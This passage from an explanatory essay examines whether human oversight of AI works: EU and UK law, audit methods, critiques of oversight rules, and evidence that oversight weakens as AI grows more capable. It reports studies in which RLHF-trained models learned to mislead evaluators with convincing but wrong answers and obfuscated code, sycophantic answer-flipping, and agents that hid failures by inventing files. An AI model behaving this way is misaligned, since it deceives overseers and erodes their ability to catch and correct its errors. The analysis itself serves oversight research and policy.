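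The Omnibus also softened a separate, general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The requirement that overseers be competent is unchanged.

### Where the standards stand

Standards are supposed to turn these general duties into something a company can follow. If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

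The European standard on human oversight was still a draft in autumn 2026. In December 2025, interim guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), pointed to a planned standard combining oversight with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own part. The German standards institute, DIN, published this draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

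The European draft covers several conditions that the Act leaves out. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer has to react, on overload, and on cases where a person can't intervene in real time. For biometric identification, it also covers the independence and competence of the reviewers.

The draft also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. But the clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, so the draft probably leaves most of the test's design to whoever carries it out.

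Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) helps organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, but guidelines on how to meet the requirements are still to come.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

Under British data-protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision is significant, extra duties apply, such as letting the person affected contest it and have a human intervene. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and not to apply it routinely.

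A British lender can therefore avoid the extra duties by showing that a person was meaningfully involved in its decisions, which gives it a reason to describe a quick signature as a review. The AI Act doesn't create this incentive, because human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

"Meaningful" can also be an easier standard to meet than "effective". Someone who reads every file and has full power to decide is probably meaningfully involved under British law, even if they miss most of the errors. The EDPS uses "meaningful" more strictly, for active involvement that improves the quality of decisions.

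### Checklists and performance tests

An organisation could try to prove that its oversight complies with the law by going through a checklist of design and staffing, or by testing how well its overseers perform. Langer and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2025 paper on testing oversight, and expect future practice to fall somewhere between them.

An auditor might use a checklist to check whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Auditors already check product safety this way. The method is cheap, and a small company can use it without hiring a psychologist. It also catches the worst cases, such as a system that nobody can stop.

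An organisation can meet every requirement on a checklist and still have overseers who miss most errors. The physicians in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, and flawed recommendations still lowered their performance by about 14 percentage points. Some organisations lack even a good checklist. An article by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document their oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

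Checklists can also grow indefinitely. Langer and colleagues note that an auditor could add requirements about the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and many other things, at any level of detail.

A performance test, such as one with planted errors, measures what the Act is meant to achieve. It can also compare two interfaces or two ways of organising the work.

Langer and colleagues warn that such tests are costly and that the result may not apply to another hospital or another version of the system. The overseer's time needn't be the main expense, since testing one reviewer on 62 planted errors and 456 verified correct outputs takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. Most of the cost is in building realistic cases and verifying the answers, and organisations that use the same system could share it. A small firm with an unusual system would have to pay for everything itself.

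An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that randomised trials of human oversight should be a compulsory part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. It said that if oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. Article 14 of the Act does not require such trials.

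A trial before sale would show whether oversight can work, but not whether it works in a particular hospital, because the provider doesn't control that hospital's caseload or night shifts. The deployer would need to run its own test.

### The missing pass mark

Neither method has an agreed standard for passing. Langer and colleagues warn that without one, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. The lack of a standard also leaves honest companies unsure whether they comply, which may discourage small businesses from using AI at all.

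A pass mark may not make sense for some duties. For example, an overseer who must prevent unfair outcomes faces several reasonable definitions of fairness that conflict.

Requiring the same minimum catch rate for every system would be a bad solution. Testers could meet it by planting easy errors, and overseers could meet it by rejecting nearly everything. Luck would also affect who passes. If overseers had to catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors, one with a true catch rate of 70% would pass about 24% of the time, and one with a true catch rate of 85% would fail about 17% of the time.

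A more sensible rule would make the organisation declare, before the test, which kinds of error it will plant, how often the system is wrong, and how much worse a missed error is than a needless override. Oversight would fail if it did more harm than good by those figures. The strict reviewer from the earlier example would pass only if the organisation had declared beforehand that a missed error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless override. The rule sets only a minimum, since oversight can be better than nothing and still not good enough for a dangerous system. A regulator could demand more where the stakes are higher, and would have to check that the declared figures were reasonable.

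### What an auditor can check

Some of the conditions for effective oversight leave good records, while others show up only when someone tests them.

| Condition | On paper | With a live test | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Shift lengths, breaks, other duties | Plant errors early and late in a shift | Whether people are as alert when they don't expect a test |
| Alert load | Alerts per person per shift, and the share that are true | Plant a true alert among the ordinary ones | Whether a quick dismissal was habit or good judgement |
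| Independence from suggestions | Whether people record their own view first | Vary the recommendation at random, or make some wrong | Whether agreement is excessive when no answer is right |
| Expertise | Qualifications, training, a list of the system's known failures | Give people the same cases with and without the AI | Whether they would spot a kind of error nobody has seen yet |
| Time | Quotas and recorded review times | Plant errors at the normal pace of work | Whether someone was reading while the file was open |
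| Authority | Written permission, past stops and what followed | Run an unannounced drill and time the stop | Fear of reprisal |

As with Cigna's review times, paper records are better at exposing bad oversight than at confirming good oversight. It therefore makes sense to inspect the paperwork first and pay for live tests only where it looks acceptable. Langer and colleagues similarly suggest a performance test wherever a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

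Live tests need some care. An auditor should time the stop button on a sedative pump only when no patient is connected. A daytime drill with the supervisor nearby may also reveal little about how a nurse would respond when alone at three in the morning.

Fear of reprisal is the hardest item in the table to check. An auditor can look up what happened to people who stopped the system needlessly, but a manager's irritation leaves no record, and a frightened employee may not confide in an auditor the manager hired. A planted fault can give indirect evidence. If several overseers didn't stop the system but can accurately describe the fault afterwards, they noticed it and something else held them back, perhaps fear, a confusing procedure or a belief that someone else would act. Private interviews could then help identify the reason.

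### Green's argument against oversight rules

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Countries as different as Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have rules of this general kind, according to Langer and colleagues, who cite Green's work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

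1. Governments use algorithms that make errors or that many people object to.
2. Policies permit this on condition that a person oversees the algorithm.
3. People are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.
4. The oversight therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
5. The promise of oversight still makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility.

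Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency that couldn't point to a human overseer would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

Green's proposal of evidence first and then a democratic review would put the burden of proof on the agency.

The third premise is too strong if it means that people can't oversee algorithms. Doctors in the simulated intensive care unit said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and Allegheny County's staff often noticed when a risk score was too low. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands. Because results vary this much, an agency can't assume that its own overseers will perform well, and that weaker premise is enough to support Green's demand for evidence.

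The fifth premise is about politics and is harder to test. Studies find that people feel more comfortable when a human is involved, and Cigna defended its claims process partly by saying that medical directors reviewed the claims. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. This evidence doesn't show how many flawed systems governments would have rejected if they hadn't been able to promise oversight.

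A defender of the AI Act could reply that the Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met other requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and risk management. Green's criticism applies more strongly to laws that restrict only fully automated decisions, because adding a person to the decision can remove the restriction.

Another reply is that while an agency gathers evidence, its staff go on making decisions without the algorithm, and they may make more mistakes than they would with it, even if it were poorly overseen. This is a good reason to keep the required evidence proportionate or to begin with a small trial, but the agency still needs evidence to know whether the algorithm would help.

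The proposal's demand for evidence could apply to both public and private systems. Democratic review is the less certain part. A public body could approve a weak study as carelessly as a tired clerk approves a claim, and it is hard to see how a private company's hiring software would go through such a process.

### The Supervisor's list of mistaken assumptions

The EDPS, which will supervise AI used by the EU's own institutions under the Act, shares many of Green's doubts but keeps human oversight as a safeguard. Its 2025 paper lists 12 assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed.

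Two concern the technology:

- The system will operate within specific, predetermined conditions.
- It will hand control to a person in unusual cases.

Seven concern the way people and systems interact:

- Automation doesn't influence human judgement.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system.
- Overseers have the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better in combination.
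- Overseers have suitable ways to override the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can help to address the system's shortcomings.

The last three concern the overseers themselves:

- They know what to do.
- They are able to do it.
- They have fitting intentions.

Most of these assumptions are sometimes true but can't be taken for granted. People who classified birds with an AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, and the display that linked an agent's earlier steps helped people reject unsafe requests. But the experiments directly contradict the claim that automation doesn't influence judgement.

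The EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time and training, and fair working conditions. It also recommends audits, checks on samples of decisions, and feedback from the people the decisions affect. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may know about an error that both the system and the overseer missed, but people who don't realise the refusal was a mistake won't report it.

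## Does oversight get weaker as AI gets more capable?

An audit tests one set of overseers on one version of a system, and the next version may be harder to oversee. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give the fullest statement of this worry. They review decades of research on automation, apply it to AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The general argument has five premises:

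1. As AI improves, its errors become rarer.
2. The remaining errors are harder to see.
3. AI produces more output than people have attention for.
4. People who stop doing the work lose the skill to judge it.
5. AI output becomes more persuasive, so people approve it more readily.

If these claims are true, overseers will catch a shrinking share of errors. Total harm could still fall, because a better system makes fewer errors.

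### Rarer errors

When a system gets better at a fixed task, its errors become rarer, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). It is less certain how far this effect extends, because the best-known laboratory demonstration had a target on 1 screen in 100, and applying it to a system that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs is extrapolation.

Errors may not become rarer as AI systems improve, because people give better systems harder work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. If the new model makes errors on these problems at the same rate as the old model did on easier ones, its overseers see errors as often as before.

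### Errors that are harder to see

Developers fix the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people overlook. Training can also make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

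Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. Another 10 people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge each model-written program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

The training used automatic substitutes for human ratings because human ratings are expensive. For programs, the substitute was a check of whether the program passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

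| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds instead of 540), so they hadn't become lazier. In the first question task, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers, worse than chance. The models had learned to invent convincing statistics, keep their arguments consistent, and write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

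Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question task, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned rewards wasn't given the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. The original researchers replied that the limited information was intentional.

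When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the question experiments with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, the result reversed, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were wrong had become more convincing.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but it shows what can happen when a system can't find the right answer and earns a reward for seeming to have found it. That situation is most likely in work that is hard to check. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that people can test software automatically and that its errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified lawyer to check it, and for a long-term plan there may be no right answer to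 compare it with.

Research planning is another example. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairwise comparisons about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

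Even on these pairs, an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Agreement would probably be lower on the pairs that were left out. Agreement also doesn't show that the preference was right, because nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which produced better research. An organisation that asks one expert to approve an AI's research plans should expect another expert to disagree fairly often.

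AI models did worse. Claude Fable 5 matched the recorded preference in 60% of 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Models do much better at research when the results can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each model chose experiments, another AI carried them out, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less computing power than the best expert to reach the same score, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

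An overseer less skilled than Opus 5.5 could still check its final score. The premise that errors become harder to see is therefore much weaker for work with a measurable result, provided the measure captures what people want. For work that depends on judgement, the premise is plausible but rests partly on extrapolation, because none of these studies followed the same overseers through several generations of a system.

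### More output than anyone can read

The best evidence on the volume of agents' work comes from Anthropic, which uses AI agents unusually heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

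*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce, and lists figures for several departments.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
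| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2% of the output.

These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute, which leaves no time to check anything. But overseers can probably skip much of the text. For example, an engineer can run a program to see whether it works without reading every note the agent made while writing it.

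Agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The person was probably in a meeting or asleep for some of that time. Without the waiting, agents could do up to five times as much work in the same time, so companies have a strong reason to ask people for fewer or quicker decisions.

Employees have adapted by managing the agents instead of reading everything. The share of their interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Managing agents isn't easy. Hochstein reports that one engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger.

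Anthropic sells these agents and is far from a typical employer, so other companies may have much less output to oversee. The study is good evidence that agents' output can outgrow the attention people have to oversee it. But it didn't measure how many errors employees missed, so the claim that more harm gets through as a result is still an inference.

### Less practice

Automation can take away the practice overseers need to keep their skills sharp, as Bainbridge argued in 1983. The evidence that AI causes people to lose skills is still limited. Some employees told Anthropic in an earlier study that they worried about losing the skills they needed to write and critique code. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. That experiment measured people as they wrote, so it is weak evidence of how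 well they would catch an AI's errors.

Future overseers may start with less practice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein points out that if companies stop hiring junior engineers, there will eventually be no senior ones. Bainbridge had the same concern about the second generation of plant operators, but this prediction about the coming decades is based on a recent change in hiring at one company.

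Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a complicated plan. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but people can learn difficult tasks, especially with feedback, as the review by Berger and colleagues suggests.

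Their other reply, that AI is changing too fast for people to adapt, is more persuasive, because what overseers have learned can go out of date with each update.

### Output that invites approval

Training can make a system's output more persuasive, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone, by favouring whatever people approve. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

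People often judge an answer by signs that are easy to imitate. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would do what its plan described.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that overseers and AI systems could make each other worse:

- a tired overseer approves an agent's work without examining it
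- the developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training
- the agent learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim
- overseers find even less reason to look closely

Some evidence supports the separate steps, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the full cycle only as a possibility. They suggest looking for it by checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired. Developers could break the cycle by leaving hasty approvals out of the training data.

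Questioning the system isn't a reliable way to test its answer either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers in 4–11% of cases. The question contains no new information, so a change of answer may mean only that the model has learned to agree with people who seem doubtful. An overseer who challenges a correct answer could end up with a wrong one and believe they had caught an error.

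### When a lower error rate means more missed errors

The number of errors that get past an overseer depends on three things:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a company replaces an AI system with one that makes a tenth as many errors per output, and the share of errors its overseers catch falls from 80% to 14%.

| | Old system | Better system, same volume | Better system, ten times the volume |
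|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 14% | 14% |
| Errors caught | 400 | 7 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 43 | 430 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

In the last column, each output is less than half as likely as before to contain a missed error, but the company has more than four times as many missed errors in total. A customer who receives one output is safer, but the company and society have more failures to deal with.

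The fall from 80% to 14% is invented, but signal detection theory shows how it could happen without anyone becoming careless. The earlier reviewer has a d' of 2.12, and a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override. Using the best threshold for each error rate, this reviewer catches 78% of errors when the error rate is 5% and 36% when it is 0.5%. If the errors also become somewhat harder to see, so that d' falls to 1.6, the reviewer catches 14%.

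Volume alone could have a similar effect. At two minutes each, the original 10,000 outputs take 333 hours to review. If the company pays for the same hours when there are 100,000 outputs, the reviewers can read only a tenth of them properly. If they catch 80% of the errors in a random tenth, they catch 8% of all the errors.

### A better system that nobody watches well

One objection to the argument is that people should care about harm, not how much of the safety comes from the overseer. The middle column of the table supports this. At the same volume, 43 errors get through with the better system, compared with 100 with the weaker one. Even if the better system had no overseer, only 50 would get through.

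The advantage disappears if the company increases its use of the system enough. With a catch rate of 14%, the better system lets through more errors than the old one once it produces more than about 23,000 outputs. The extra outputs have benefits too, so more errors don't prove that the company made a bad choice.

The severity of the errors also matters. If the better system's errors were on average less than a quarter as harmful as the old system's, total harm would fall even at ten times the volume. But people may also trust a better system with riskier work, so even with a low average error rate, one of the 430 missed errors could delete a hospital's records.

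Anthropic's workforce study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, offers some support for the objection. Code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, and engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. However, if the rate of reversals stays the same, five times as much code means five times as much to reverse. People also reverse only the faults they find, so this measure would miss the errors that concern critics. The engineers who adopted agents early may also have differed from the others.

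A stronger version of the objection is that better training will eventually make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences won't help if people prefer fluent and agreeable output. Their reply is convincing for now, but it doesn't show that oversight will always be necessary. A company could test whether oversight is still needed by comparing the harm from reviewed and unreviewed outputs.

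### AI that helps people find errors

More capable AI can also help overseers. It can criticise another system's answer, write tests for its code, split a long task into parts that are easier to check, or argue against the other system in a debate. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

Few studies have directly tested AI-assisted review. In one of them, the trial described earlier, physicians did better when they saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and other models' ratings of its advice. Most other evidence is about AI reviewers working alone.

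The share of weak work an AI reviewer catches can depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared AI models' verdicts on whether research proposals were sound with those of experts. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified only 5.4% of the weak proposals and approved every good one. When told to be more critical, it identified 55.6% but rejected about a quarter of the good ones.

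Most of this change probably came from the model becoming much more willing to object. It may have become no better at telling weak proposals from good ones, which is the ability d' measures. Its d' was about 0.8 with the critical instructions. With ordinary instructions, d' can't be calculated because the model made no false alarms, but a false alarm rate of 1% would have given about 0.7.

A reviewer can agree with most labels and still miss every risky case. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge agreed with 72.2% of a researcher's labels for safety risk but found none of the 11 cases the researcher had labelled risky. A judge that called every case safe would have agreed with 79.6%. The same person wrote the cases and the labels, so the result is better evidence about how to score AI reviewers than about how good they are.

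If a person and an AI reviewer miss different errors, using both catches more errors than using either alone. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, the AI reviewer catches 80, and a person catches half of the errors in whatever they read. If the person reads everything and their mistakes are independent of the AI reviewer's, only 10 errors escape. If the person reads only what the AI reviewer flags, at least 20 escape. If the person reads everything but trusts the AI reviewer's approval so much that they catch only 1 in 10 of the errors it missed, 18 escape.

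Anthropic's permission experiment suggests that people and AI tend to miss the same errors. The testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. If the two sets of mistakes had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6.

AI reviewers can also share blind spots with each other. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven omissions, so adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

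None of these experiments tested whether an AI reviewer is especially likely to miss errors made by a model similar to itself. Researchers could test this by collecting errors the reviewer misses, then comparing how many of them people catch with and without its help. Until someone does, companies would be safer checking an AI's work with a different kind of model and having people read some of the outputs the AI reviewer approved.

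Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but argue that they aren't enough. An explanation can anchor the reader's judgment, and no interface makes up for an overly long shift. They therefore also recommend breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without AI. An advantage of planted errors and audits is that they don't rely on overseers to notice their own fatigue.

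### Plans, samples and trends

People can oversee a system without inspecting every action, by approving a plan, reading a random sample of outputs, or watching for changes in the error rate. Managers oversee large organisations this way, and the growth of meta-work suggests that Anthropic's staff are moving towards it too.

Overseers have less to read if they review plans, but agents don't always do what they planned. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or using sources other than the ones the user asked for. Someone who reads only the plan and the final summary could miss this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against the raw record of what the agent did, which software could partly automate.

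Random sampling works best against errors that share a cause. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors in 100,000 outputs come from a single fault. A reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs at random, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, will see about three of these 300 errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors they read, they have a 91% chance of catching at least one of them. If the company then finds and fixes the fault, it removes 60% of all the errors, far more than the reviewer could have corrected one at a time.

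Samples are worse at revealing gradual changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, a company would need to compare two samples of about 4,700 outputs each. It would also need reviewers who recognise the errors. If reviewers catch a smaller share each year, a rising error rate could look stable, so the company should also plant known errors in the samples to measure the share they catch.

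Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions offers almost no protection against a single disastrous one. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the actions has a 99% chance of missing it, and even a reviewer who finds it may do so too late. For actions such as deleting a database or transferring a large sum, the company can block the agent from acting without a person's approval, as long as such requests stay rare.
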